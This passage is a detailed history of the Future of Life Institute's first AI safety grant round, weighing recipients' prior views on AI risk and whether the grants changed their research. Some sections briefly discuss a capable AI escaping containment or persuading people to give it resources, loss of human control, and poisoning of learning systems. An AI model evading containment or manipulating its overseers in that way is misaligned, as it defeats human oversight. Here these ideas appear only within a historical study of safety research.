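Open Philanthropy, whose staff knew many of the applicants personally, provides an outside check on the first group. It counted eight grants to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, and two to CFAR and its summer program, which were Salamon's and Steinhardt's. It didn't name the eight or say whether the two counts overlap. If they don't, its total is also ten.

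### The ten from risk-focused circles

Of everyone FLI funded, Bostrom had the longest record of concern about AI risk. In 1998 he was already arguing online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded MIRI, about whether a superintelligent machine would necessarily be moral. Bostrom doubted it, while Yudkowsky was then optimistic. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* included a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the concern to a wide audience. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had therefore endorsed the largest recipient's central argument five months before he pledged the money.

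Fallenstein's conference biography describes mathematical research on "Friendly AI", a name the MIRI circle used for powerful AI with goals that are safe for people, and mentions the problems that arise when an AI reasons about future versions of itself. Fallenstein and Nate Soares wrote MIRI's research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which came out at the end of 2014. Fallenstein's FLI grant has the same title, making it one of the clearest cases of FLI funding a plan that already existed.

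Grace, also at MIRI, studied how quickly algorithms improve, how people had responded to earlier technological threats, and when change had come abruptly. Her biography lists these questions but not her answers. Still, someone preparing for a dangerous technology would ask them, and MIRI, which was founded to prepare for one, paid her to study them.

The other cases with a clear record are quick to tell:

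- Salamon had co-written *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), which argued that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value.
- Sotala had surveyed proposals for dealing with the danger in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, written with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and published in a physics journal in late 2014.
- Baum had co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research group, in 2011.
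- Cotton-Barratt was a co-author, with Bostrom and others, of *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy paper that named AI among the technologies that could threaten civilisation.
- Christiano, a Berkeley graduate student in theoretical computer science, had written essays by the end of 2014 on how people could keep control of very capable AI systems.

The evidence for Evans and Steinhardt is weaker. Both were doctoral students who had attended the conference and signed the letter. Evans's biography covers his work on probabilistic software and models of human thinking, and Steinhardt's covers machine learning, programming contests and Ultimate Frisbee, but neither mentions a risk from AI. Steinhardt published an essay on the long-term and short-term challenges of making AI safe in June 2015, more than three months after the deadline. The table gives both men "general safety concern"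 because they signed the letter.

This is almost certainly too low for at least one of them, since people rarely spend their spare time on a CFAR summer program or fly to Puerto Rico to discuss superintelligence if they are only mildly interested in software reliability. But the test is meant to exclude such guesses, and this one would apply equally to any professor who attended the conference.

Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, was already giving money to Bostrom's institute, MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, according to his biography. The people FLI funded from those three organisations (Bostrom, Fallenstein, Grace and Baum) received $1,899,310 in total, 28% of the round. Musk and Open Philanthropy provided the money for these grants and a panel chose the winners, but FLI already knew of these recipients.

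FLI advertised the grants to people already convinced of AI risk as well as to mainstream researchers. *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI grants*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people had discussed the dangers of AI for years, shared the call and expressed hope that members would send in proposals.

### Wallach, Roff and Asaro

Three recipients had built careers on the ethics and law of autonomous machines. Together they received $433,892, about 6% of the money. They fit neither of the usual accounts of the program, because they were already concerned about machines, though mostly about issues other than superintelligence.

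Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, had written *Moral Machines* (2009) with the philosopher Colin Allen, on how to teach robots right from wrong. His biography lists "friendly AI" as one of several names for the book's field, along with machine ethics, machine morality and computational morality. Fallenstein's biography instead uses the phrase for research on keeping a superintelligence's goals safe.

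Wallach's next book, *A Dangerous Master: How to Keep Technology from Slipping Beyond Our Control*, is about technology in general, though its title suggests concern about catastrophic risk. It was due out on 2 June 2015, after the applications closed, although the conference biography had announced it in January. The cautious code for him is "general safety concern." His $180,000 grant was for work on control and responsible innovation in autonomous machines, a subject he had been writing about for years.

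Roff, then a visiting professor at the University of Denver, studied the ethics of war. In January 2015 she listed her interests as cyber warfare, lethal autonomous weapons, unmanned vehicles and new military technologies, and in 2014 she had published *The Strategic Robot Problem* on autonomous weapons. She spoke in the conference's session on law and ethics. FLI gave her $136,918 to study lethal autonomous weapons and meaningful human control, which continued her existing work.

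The signature list can be badly misleading. Asaro is counted among the fourteen with no early sign of concern because he is not on it, but in 2009 he had co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons. His 2012 article *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* argued that people have a duty not to hand decisions about killing to machines. He had a longer public record on the dangers of AI than most of the professors who signed.

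His grant broadened his subject from weapons to the regulation of autonomous agents in general. This was a modest change, since he had already written about who is responsible when a robot does harm.

### The thirteen who remain

With Asaro moved, thirteen of the fourteen recipients remain in the group with no earlier concern found. Their grants total $1,868,262, or 28% of the money, and include some of the largest to universities, such as Liang's and Ermon's. If the program recruited anyone new to AI safety, it was most likely someone in this group. But these researchers are also the most likely to have relabelled existing work as safety research, and the record from before March 2015 would look the same in both cases.

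Several of the thirteen are doubtful for other reasons.

Kumar may belong with the risk-focused group. His FLI project, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, examined whether a program can trust its successor, a problem MIRI was also working on. By January 2017 he was presenting the project with Fallenstein at an FLI conference. Their slides, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017), list his affiliation as an Australian research laboratory but give a MIRI email address for him. Kumar and Fallenstein call proofs about AI in general premature, because nobody yet knows what to specify, and identify one area where such methods could already help. The evidence doesn't settle whether he was working with MIRI before he applied. Moving him would add only $36,750 to the risk-focused group's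 funding but would bring its recipients to eleven.

Steunebrink had spent years thinking about how to build self-improving machines. *Bounded Seed-AGI* (2014), which he co-wrote, described a system that would start from a small amount of code and keep improving itself after it left the laboratory, within limits set by its designers. The paper presents this as an achievement. He first showed clear concern in his proposal for the FLI competition, a project to test whether such systems stay benevolent as they grow. He could be the best example on the list of a researcher the grants recruited, or he could have found new funding for a machine he was already building.

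Platzer and Rubinstein are borderline cases. Platzer had spent years proving that the software in cars, trains and aircraft behaves safely, and Rubinstein had co-written *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), on how attackers can fool or corrupt systems that learn from data. The table leaves them out because their worries were about software and security, with no claim that AI was a special danger. It would also be reasonable to count a career in reliability as "a stated worry about reliability". Both would then have voiced general safety concern long before FLI existed, and the number of recipients with nothing found would drop from fifteen to thirteen.

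Conitzer's case shows why the cut-off date matters. He, Selman and Steinhardt all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. But Conitzer signed it eight years after he applied for the grant, so his signature doesn't show that he was worried when he applied. FLI's money or ChatGPT could just as well have persuaded him by 2023.

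There is little evidence either way about the other thirteen. More than 8,600 people had signed the letter by the end of 2015, but only 112 names are in print, so some of the thirteen may have signed it. Any who did so in January or February would move into the "general" column. Others may have expressed a view in a lecture or an interview that was not recorded. Counting only recipients also leaves out the rest of each team. Nicholas Hay, one of Russell's doctoral students, went to Puerto Rico with what his biography calls a longstanding interest in AI that learns to share human values. A professor with no public views on the subject could have applied because of a student like Hay.

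## What had the mainstream professors said about AI risk before they applied?

Ten of FLI's recipients were computer science professors who had signed the open letter early or had sat on an AAAI panel about the long-term future of AI. They were Thomas Dietterich, David Parkes, Francesca Rossi, Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, Moshe Vardi, Manuela Veloso, Daniel Weld, Michael Wellman and Michael Wooldridge. Together they received $1,836,677, or 27% of the first round.

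Several of them had given their views in essays, talks and a committee report, which are better evidence than a signature. Only Russell had plainly warned that people could lose control of AI. The others who had said anything mostly wanted more reliable machines or worried about jobs, and some thought the fear of losing control was far-fetched.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, set up the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Selman. According to AAAI, it had 25 members, including five who later won FLI grants: Selman, Dietterich, Parkes, Veloso and Wellman. All five went to its main meeting in February 2009 at Asilomar, the California conference centre where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said he had set up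 the panel because so many people were voicing worries about intelligent machines that AAAI would have had to make some kind of statement sooner or later.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that studied these questions thought such outcomes so unlikely that it suggested explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, also played down the comparison with 1975, writing that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, while AI researchers openly admitted that progress in their field had been somewhat disappointing.

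But the sceptics still agreed that research would be valuable on how to understand and verify everything a complex system might do, to reduce surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. A second subgroup, on shorter-term problems, recommended machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and smoother handovers between machines and people. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI to study their targets before attacking them. A third discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system did harm, including a system that chose targets for weapons.

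Apart from privacy and the emotional effects of lifelike robots, most of this could have appeared unchanged in a 2015 FLI proposal. The open letter cites the panel as an earlier response to the same considerations.

Not every panel member shared this "overall" view. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, thought it inevitable that machines would one day design smarter versions of themselves, and called this "incredibly dangerous". Scott Alexander's 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* includes that remark in a list of respected researchers who took the danger seriously. McAllester did not win an FLI grant, but his view shows that the panel's finding can't be attributed to each of its members.

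It fits some of the five recipients better than others. Selman co-wrote the report. The programme in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists Dietterich and Parkes among the presenters of the panel's conclusions at a conference in July 2009, so they were at least willing to speak for the panel. Veloso and Wellman took part, but there is no record of which side they were on.

### Selman: "no high urgency", then a change of mood

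By January 2015 Selman thought opinion had shifted. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk at the Puerto Rico conference, he recalled that the 2009 panel had wanted careful study but had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings had come from outside the field, and AI researchers had found them alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, and progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

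His main explanation was machine perception. For fifty years researchers had built methods for planning, search and reasoning that relied on something else to tell the machine what was in front of it, and nothing could do that well. Now that systems were starting to see and hear, those older methods could be used in the real world. Selman also credited deep learning, large amounts of data labelled by ordinary people, and commercial investment on a scale new to the field. He thought combining these techniques could change AI systems fundamentally, though he listed common sense and the deeper meaning of language as important unknowns.

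Selman was much less sure what anyone should do. The biologists of 1975 had faced immediate risks and could contain their experiments physically. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but they could hardly ban face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomous systems that self-driving cars need. He preferred safeguards, either mathematical proofs that a system would stay within set limits or a separate AI module that monitored it as it ran.

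These slides are the best evidence that any of the five panel members had changed their mind, but that evidence is limited. Selman was describing his colleagues' mood and cited no survey. In his title he posed a question about the intelligence explosion, "Science or fiction?", and he did not answer it. It is also unclear when FLI posted the slides, so they may not count as a public statement made before applications closed on 1 March. They do show what he was prepared to tell an audience two months earlier. He had come to treat human-level AI as something to prepare for, which is not the same as saying he feared it.

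### Russell: a long-standing fear

Russell's record needs much less interpretation. In spring 2014 he wrote an article with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek on superintelligent machines, which CSER promoted under the heading of complacency about AI risk. He and Peter Norvig had already asked AI researchers what would happen if they succeeded, in their textbook first published in the mid-1990s. *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of Russell's slides on FLI's website, reused that passage and warned that the field might be "running blindfolded" towards the biggest event in human history.

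He made the argument in a short essay for Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers one question every year. The 2015 question was about machines that think. He wrote that AI researchers build systems that get better at achieving a given goal, but leave the choice of goal to others. A machine that gets better at achieving its goal may still make bad decisions, because the goal may be wrong. If machines become more capable than people while their goals differ from ours, the result could be "species-ending problems".

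In his slides he added that small omissions matter. If a designer leaves something people value out of a machine's goal, the machine's best plan will often push that thing to an extreme, because nothing in the goal prevents this.

Russell proposed value learning, in which machines learn what people value by watching what they do. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning can work out that coffee matters to that person, without learning to want coffee itself. He expected difficulties, since people are inconsistent and weak-willed and disagree about values. But he was fairly hopeful, because there is plenty of evidence about human behaviour and companies would need to solve the problem before they could sell domestic robots. A cautious machine could also ask questions before doing anything drastic.

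Russell rejected several popular versions of the fear of AI. He told audiences that few researchers thought superintelligence was imminent, and that a machine could be dangerous without malice or an army of robots. To people who thought superintelligence would never happen, he pointed out that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of atomic power in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

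Russell is the clearest case of FLI funding a professor for a view he already held. He was worried about AI risk and had proposed a remedy before he applied, and his grant was for value learning.

### Dietterich: doubtful about doomsday, keen on safety research

Dietterich, AAAI's president when the competition opened, said more about AI risk in the first three months of 2015 than any other recipient in this group except perhaps Russell. People at the time disagreed about what he meant.

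On 26 January, eleven days after Musk's pledge, a computing research blog published the opening of *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by Dietterich and Horvitz (2015). They described three kinds of risk: programming errors, cyberattacks and what they called the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine follows an instruction too literally. For example, a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might run over pedestrians. They treated fears of superintelligence as another case of people failing to instruct a machine properly. Their solution was a machine that works out what people intend, monitors itself for faults and stops to ask for directions when necessary.

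They also wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". A LessWrong user quoted this in a post criticizing the statement, and readers complained that the quotation and the post's title were misleading. One of those readers was apparently Jacob Steinhardt, who also later received an FLI grant. The post is still up under the title *(misleading title removed)*.

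The missing sentences did change the impression. Dietterich and Horvitz went on to say that much work remained and called on government agencies and philanthropic initiatives to fund it. They also said that nobody should put AI in charge of dangerous systems without strong assurance that it would behave safely. The post's author replied that they had still ignored the main point, that superintelligence would make control a different and harder problem. He suspected that they did not really believe superintelligence was possible.

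For Dietterich, at least, that was wrong. His own answer to the Edge question appeared as Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, and it takes the idea seriously enough to break it into four steps. A machine would have to:

1. run experiments on the world, because reasoning alone rarely produces new knowledge;
2. discover new shortcuts for problems whose cost, as computer scientists then understood it, grows exponentially with their size;
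3. design new hardware and algorithms that use those shortcuts;
4. give its creations the autonomy and resources to do the same again.

He thought only the last step was dangerous. He knew of no system that had taken it, and he expected most of the systems a machine designed to fail, but he could not rule out an intelligence explosion after enough attempts. He therefore wanted people to limit the resources that an automated designer could pass on, and never to give autonomy to systems they didn't understand and couldn't control.

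Dietterich and Russell differed mainly on how hard it would be to contain an AI system. Some people worried that a devious machine could persuade people to give it more resources. Dietterich thought this made a good story, but that limits were easy to set in practice because engineers set them every day when they test new devices. Russell was less confident. He noted in his slides that nobody could completely seal off a useful system, and that a machine could affect the world through an internet connection alone, since people do so with words.

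Dietterich was already competing for some of Musk's money when an interview with him was published on 24 March, after first applications had closed. In it, he again ranked mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks above machines running amok. He also said that the money would support important and needed work, according to Stauth (2015) in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*.

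Dietterich is the hardest of the ten to classify. He thought an intelligence explosion was possible and wanted rules to prevent it, so he could fairly count as having voiced catastrophic-risk concern, which would bring the total to ten recipients. The previous section's table gives him the lower code, "general safety concern", which seems better because he thought the danger was remote and manageable. Either way, his FLI proposal for cautious machines is very close to what he and Horvitz had recommended in January.

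### Weld, Vardi and Rossi: three other kinds of concern

Weld's technical work on safety went back the furthest. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to build software that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must not harm people, even when ordered to. They called the paper a "call to arms" and argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe.

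In one of their modest examples, a robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a program that has to free up disk space deletes someone's only copy of a document. To prevent this, Weld and Etzioni gave the program two kinds of rule. One requires that a condition that holds at the start still hold after every step of the plan. The other only requires the program to put things back when it has finished.

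Before adding an action to its plan, the program checks each of the action's effects against the absolute rules. If it finds a conflict, it can check whether the harm already existed, avoid the circumstances in which the action does harm, or make the action harmless, for instance by copying the file to tape before deleting it. If none of these works, it drops the action and looks for another way. An absolute rule overrides a direct human order, but a tidying rule doesn't.

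Weld had therefore been asking how to make a machine do what people mean for two decades before Musk's pledge, but not what happens if the machine is smarter than its users. A researcher can work on the first question without worrying about the second. Weld's co-author Oren Etzioni, another member of the AAAI panel, is the signer whose essay had dismissed the fear of extermination.

Vardi worried that machines would replace human workers. He published an essay about this in The Atlantic in October 2012, which a blog copied in full as Freethought Manifesto's *The Consequences Of Machine Intelligence* (2012). He believed that by 2045 machines would be able to do a very large part of human work, if not all of it. He argued that earlier machines had competed with human muscle but the new ones would also compete with human brains, so the usual reassurance that new jobs always appear might not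 hold. He warned that people faced being "out-competed by our own creations".

He rejected the suggestion that everyone could simply enjoy the leisure, because he thought work was essential to human well-being and the whole economy would need rebuilding. But he distanced himself from "Singularitarians", whom he placed outside the mainstream, and was not ready to endorse a call to give up dangerous lines of research. He wanted people to discuss the consequences. His FLI-funded summit was meant to counter alarmist coverage, although he had written a fairly alarming essay himself.

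Rossi is the best example of someone whose interest was recent in 2015. She had been an academic computer scientist for more than twenty years before a sabbatical at Harvard's multidisciplinary Radcliffe Institute. She told IBM (2020) that conversations there led her to think about ethical questions in AI. In Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022) she placed the sabbatical in 2015, but it had probably begun by the time she signed the letter in January, because the letter's printed list already gives her a Harvard affiliation. The same list describes her as co-chair of an AAAI committee on the impact of AI and ethical issues.

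By Rossi's own account, a year among artists and scholars from other fields drew her into the subject at about the time of the grant. The grant may have kept her in it. No earlier statement from her about losing control of machines has turned up.

### Four professors with almost no record

Very little survives of what Parkes, Veloso, Wellman and Wooldridge thought before they applied.

His signature is the only evidence of what Wooldridge, who headed Oxford's computer science department, thought about AI risk before he applied. The publisher's blurb for one of his later books, reproduced by the Dutch bookseller Donner, describes the book as exposing "misplaced fears" about AI. The blurb is marketing copy from years after the grant, but it makes it less likely that he signed out of fear.

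Parkes sat on the panel, presented its findings and signed the letter. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning* (2015), a profile published five months after the awards, describes his work at the intersection of economics and computer science. It starts from the idea that computers can be rational in ways people can't, which is not really a warning about AI.

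The only record of Veloso's views on risk dates from just after she applied. At a debate in Washington in mid-2015, she said that most technologies carry risks but that the benefits outweigh them, according to *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), from the think tank ITIF. She also called for more research money to build protections into future AI. ITIF published its account on 1 July, the day FLI announced her grant. Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI, who also took part in the debate, were noticeably more worried.

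Two weeks later Ashbrook (2015), introducing Veloso on an American radio programme, described her research as helping robots explain their behaviour to people. She had been a member of the AAAI panel that recommended work of that kind in 2009. This suggests a connection, but it doesn't show that the panel gave her the idea or that she had worried about the problem in between.

In their 1994 paper, Weld and Etzioni cited Wellman, along with Russell, among researchers who were trying to make it practical for machines to weigh how good or bad each outcome would be. That work bears directly on how a machine might represent harm, so the citation is evidence that Wellman had relevant expertise, but not that he was worried about AI risk.

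### Which view did the grants reward?

The table covers statements made before 1 March 2015. For Parkes, Veloso and Wellman it counts the panel's findings as a group view only.

| Professor | Grant | On loss of control | On reliability, ethics or jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | $342,727 | Warned of it repeatedly | Wanted machines to learn human values |
| Rossi | $275,000 | Nothing found | Co-chaired AAAI's ethics committee |
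| Dietterich | $200,000 | Possible, but unlikely and preventable | Errors, cyberattacks, over-literal machines |
| Parkes | $200,000 | Only the panel's scepticism | Signed the letter |
| Veloso | $200,000 | Only the panel's scepticism | Only the panel's recommendations |
| Weld | $200,000 | Nothing found | Called for safe software agents in 1994 |
| Wellman | $200,000 | Only the panel's scepticism | Only the panel's recommendations |
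| Wooldridge | $125,000 | Nothing found | Signed the letter |
| Vardi | $69,000 | Kept his distance from such fears | Expected machines to take most work |
| Selman | $24,950 | Sceptical in 2009, more open by 2015 | Wanted verification and safeguards |

The claim that FLI rewarded professors who already feared losing control of AI clearly holds for one of the ten, who received $342,727. A generous reading would also include Dietterich and Selman, bringing the total to $567,677, or 31% of what the group received.

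The claim is much stronger for the milder view that AI needs deliberate work to make it reliable, ethical or socially tolerable. Six of the ten (Russell, Rossi, Dietterich, Weld, Vardi and Selman) had expressed that view in some way beyond a signature, and they received $1,111,677, or 61%. It was also the only view that FLI's call required applicants to share, at least nominally.

It may still be wrong to say that FLI rewarded existing views. People who have published on a problem usually know more about it, and FLI's reviewers scored qualifications, so a panel with no interest in anyone's opinions might also have picked Russell, Dietterich and Weld. Veloso and Wellman, who received $400,000 between them, are better evidence against the claim than for it.

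### Had opinion shifted before the money?

One could still argue that the program came too late to change minds because the field had already changed its view on its own. Selman's slides are the main support for that argument. Russell had also noticed that senior researchers who had never voiced concern in public were telling him privately that the issue was serious, a remark that Slate Star Codex quoted in 2015. AAAI's interest also continued after the panel. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced a new long-term study at Stanford back to the panel.

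The list of signers is consistent with this account. At least eight of the 25 panel members are among the 112 printed names, although the panel was sceptical overall. McAllester, the panel member with the most alarming views, is not on the list, so signing was not a good measure of how worried a member was. Not everyone on the panel changed their views, either. By 2015 Andrew Ng, another member, was one of the researchers journalists most often quoted against the idea that AI threatened humanity.

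On the other side, Open Philanthropy's staff began looking into AI risk before 2015, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* records that they first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. Many professors may have privately changed their minds, but few had published anything about it.

The dated statements show a smaller shift than Selman's slides might suggest. In 2009 the panel thought loss of control unlikely, wanted some research on it and gave priority to nearer-term problems. Dietterich held more or less the same position in January 2015, but with more urgency, and he was now asking philanthropists to pay for the work. Musk may have contributed to that urgency before he gave any money, since Dietterich and Horvitz began their statement by noting that famous people had spent the past year warning of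 the threat from AI.

FLI was also part of the shift that supposedly came before its grants. Selman gave his talk at FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, which Dietterich also attended. That conference may have done more than the grants to make the subject respectable. If so, the professors were readier to apply in March than they would have been in December, and Musk's pledge deserves only part of the credit. But Selman told the conference that there was no consensus on what AI researchers should do, so a funder could still have considerable influence.

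## Did the grants change what mainstream researchers worked on?

The grants changed what most mainstream researchers worked on only a little. Ten of the computer scientists FLI funded left enough of a record to compare their work before and after the grant. One moved into a subject that was new to him, six asked new questions about their existing work, and three continued what they had been doing.

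After following the projects for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy, one of the funders, wrote that it had become somewhat more concerned about proposals that "nominally address" safety while the researchers continue work they would have done anyway. It contrasted these with attempts to solve open problems in AI control or reliability. It didn't name anyone because it didn't want to damage reputations based on a rough impression.

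The worry that grants pay for old work under a new label combines two complaints that don't always both apply. A researcher may continue old work that was already about reliability, in which case the grant changes nothing but still pays for safety research. Relabelling is worse, because the researcher's plans have little to do with safety until safety money is available.

### Matching papers to grants

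The best evidence that a grant paid for a paper is the paper's own acknowledgements. Two of Stuart Russell's papers name FLI in theirs. For most of the other recipients, the link comes from FLI's list of papers by its grant winners, which is overly inclusive. The list on FLI's program page has 43 entries, including a technical report dated 2013, two years before the competition. FLI's 2016 annual report drops that entry, leaving 42, but still gives the total as 43. It also calls all the papers peer-reviewed, although several are working papers. Being on the list shows that a paper came from a recipient's team, but not that the money made a difference.

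In the table, a "new direction" is work on a subject the recipient had apparently not published on. An "extension" is work on a new question within an existing line of research, and a "continuation" is the next step in work already under way. The paper counts come from the 2016 annual report.

| Recipient | Work before the grant | Funded project | Papers credited | Judgement | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
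| Conitzer | Game theory, voting, markets | Machines that make moral judgements | 1 | New direction | Fairly firm |
| Russell | Inferring goals from behaviour | A cooperative version of the same | 3 | Extension | Firm |
| Liang | Learning with hidden variables | Models that detect their own failures | 2 | Extension | Fairly firm |
| Dietterich | Machine learning, anomaly detection | Acting safely amid "unknown unknowns" | 1 | Extension | Fairly firm |
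| Veloso | Robots that work alongside people | Robots that explain themselves | 2 | Extension | Fairly firm |
| Weld | Safe planning in 1994, then mostly other subjects | Planning without harmful side effects | 0 | Extension | Weak |
| Li | Recognising objects in images | More robust deep networks | 0 | Extension | Weak |
| Ziebart | Worst-case prediction from biased samples | The same, with costs for different errors | 2 | Continuation | Firm |
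| Ermon | Probability estimates with guarantees | The same, for autonomous systems | 4 | Continuation | Firm |
| Rubinstein | Attacks on learning systems | Software to test for such attacks | 0 | Continuation | Firm |

### Ermon, Ziebart and Rubinstein: the same work as before

Stefano Ermon has more papers on FLI's list than anyone else in the table, and they are the clearest continuation of earlier work. He studies how to calculate probabilities that can't be worked out directly. A model with 100 yes-or-no variables, for example, has 2^100 possible states, far too many to add up. Ermon cuts the states down at random until a computer can handle what remains.

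To estimate how many states meet some condition, his method adds random parity rules one at a time, for example that an even number of variables 3, 17 and 42 must be "yes". Each rule eliminates about half the remaining states, so if some states typically survive ten rules but none survive eleven, there were about 2^10, or 1,024. The computer only has to check whether any states are left, not count them, and there is a mathematical limit on how wrong the answer is likely to be.

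Ermon had published this idea in 2013 with Carla Gomes, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman, who later won an FLI grant of his own. The four papers credited to Ermon's grant, three of them co-written by Sabharwal, refine it. One studies how short the parity rules can be, since short rules are easier for a computer to check but split the states less evenly. Another studies ways to split the states besides parity rules.

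FLI had scheduled its first payments for 1 September 2015. Two of the four papers appeared at the AAAI conference the following February, which had a mid-September submission deadline, and a third was online by October. Ermon had known since July that he had won a grant, but these dates also make it very unlikely that he started the papers with FLI's money.

Ermon's proposal was still connected to safety. A self-driving car that badly misjudges the chance of a pedestrian stepping out is dangerous, and he wanted estimates that come with a certificate of accuracy. But better estimates help almost any AI system, safe or not. He comes closest of the ten to Open Philanthropy's description.

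Brian Ziebart's grant continued his earlier work just as clearly, but that work was already about a safety problem. Most learning programs are built on the assumption that new cases will resemble the ones they trained on, and the programs often become more confident when the cases don't. Ziebart began his summary by observing that "I don't know" is a safe and appropriate answer to many questions.

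His solution treats prediction as a game. The program chooses its predictions, and an opponent then chooses the true answers to make those predictions look as bad as possible, as long as the answers fit the statistics of the training data. Where there is plenty of data, the opponent has little freedom and the program can be confident. Where there is almost none, the opponent can choose nearly anything, so the program does best to spread its probability across the possible answers.

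Anqi Liu and Ziebart had worked this out by 2014, in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*. In their version, the program computes a score for each answer, then multiplies it by the ratio of how common such a case was in training to how common it is now. A score of 2.2 means 90% confidence in an ordinary classifier, but if such cases are now ten times as common as they were in training, the score shrinks to 0.22 and the confidence to about 55%.

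Under the grant, Ziebart's team published a version of the 2014 method for predicting quantities instead of categories, and a related method for choosing among several categories. FLI described the first as a way to adapt to "sample selection biases", which is the 2014 paper's subject in almost the same words. The version for quantities appeared at the same conference as the paper that Ermon's team put online in October 2015, so it was probably finished at about the same time. Ziebart already worked on what machines should do when they don't know enough, so he didn't need to relabel his research, and FLI paid for more of it.

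Benjamin Rubinstein is a similar case. He proposed software that looks for ways to fool a trained system, or to corrupt it by tampering with its training data. The software searches for an attack by repeatedly making the small change to the data that most increases the system's errors. Rubinstein and his colleagues had already shown in 2009 how an attacker could gradually poison a program that watches network traffic for anomalies, and he had helped write the 2011 overview *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The new part of his proposal was a general tool that others could use.

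FLI credited no 2016 paper to his grant. It did list a paper he co-wrote on privacy in statistical inference, but under David Parkes's grant.

### Liang: estimating errors without the answers

Before the grant, Percy Liang of Stanford had published nothing that voiced concern about AI, so he is a good test of whether the program recruited anyone. He proposed to study how learning systems fail when conditions change, and how they could notice. He wrote that a self-driving car might do well in every test and then perform arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster.

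The paper that fits this best is Steinhardt and Liang's *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016). They wanted to estimate how often a model makes mistakes on unfamiliar data when the right answers aren't available, which is impossible without further assumptions.

The method estimates programs' accuracy from how often they agree. For example, three programs might label pictures as cats or dogs and make unrelated mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time, any two will agree on 82% of the pictures, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If each is right only 80% of the time, any two will agree on 68%. Anyone can measure agreement without knowing which pictures are really cats.

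The programs can differ in accuracy. Three programs make three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Two programs give only one equation for two unknowns, so the method needs at least three. But programs that were right only 10% of the time would also agree on 82% of pictures, so agreement can't distinguish a good labeller from one that has swapped the words "cat" and "dog". Steinhardt and Liang avoid this problem by assuming that the model's labels at least roughly match the true ones.

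Earlier researchers had used this idea with separate programs whose answers were simply right or wrong. Steinhardt and Liang applied it to a single model by splitting each input into three parts, and extended it to the graded measures of error that programs use in training. They average the products of the three parts' scores, then solve for how each part behaves when the true answer is, for example, a 7. In practice the number of examples needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible answers. It doesn't depend on the size of the model or on how different the new data are from the old.

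For this to work, the three parts must be independent once the true answer is fixed. Real data rarely meets this condition, so Steinhardt and Liang built test images that did. They combined three different pictures of the same handwritten digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on these, then dimmed the test images more and more towards the edges and accurately estimated its errors from 10,000 unlabelled examples. Retraining the model on the unlabelled images made it slightly worse than the original when the images had changed little, but much better when they had changed a lot. Steinhardt and Liang called the independence rule the most restrictive part of their approach and left open what happens when the parts are somewhat dependent.

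Liang had been using averages of this kind to fit models with hidden variables since at least 2012, and the paper's experiments start from an algorithm that he and Arun Chaganty had implemented in 2013. "Extension" seems the right word because he had used these methods to learn hidden structure and was now using them to find out when a model was failing. The June 2016 version of the paper has no acknowledgements, so the link to the grant depends on FLI's list, although the paper closely matches what Liang had proposed.

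The other paper on the list, by Fereshte Khani, Martin Rinard and Liang, describes a program that answers only when every explanation consistent with its training data gives the same answer. Otherwise it outputs "don't know."

### Koh and Liang: which examples taught the model this?

Liang's best-known work from the grant period, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), traces a model's predictions back to its training data rather than asking whether they are wrong. Its method estimates how a prediction would have changed if a particular example had been missing from that data.

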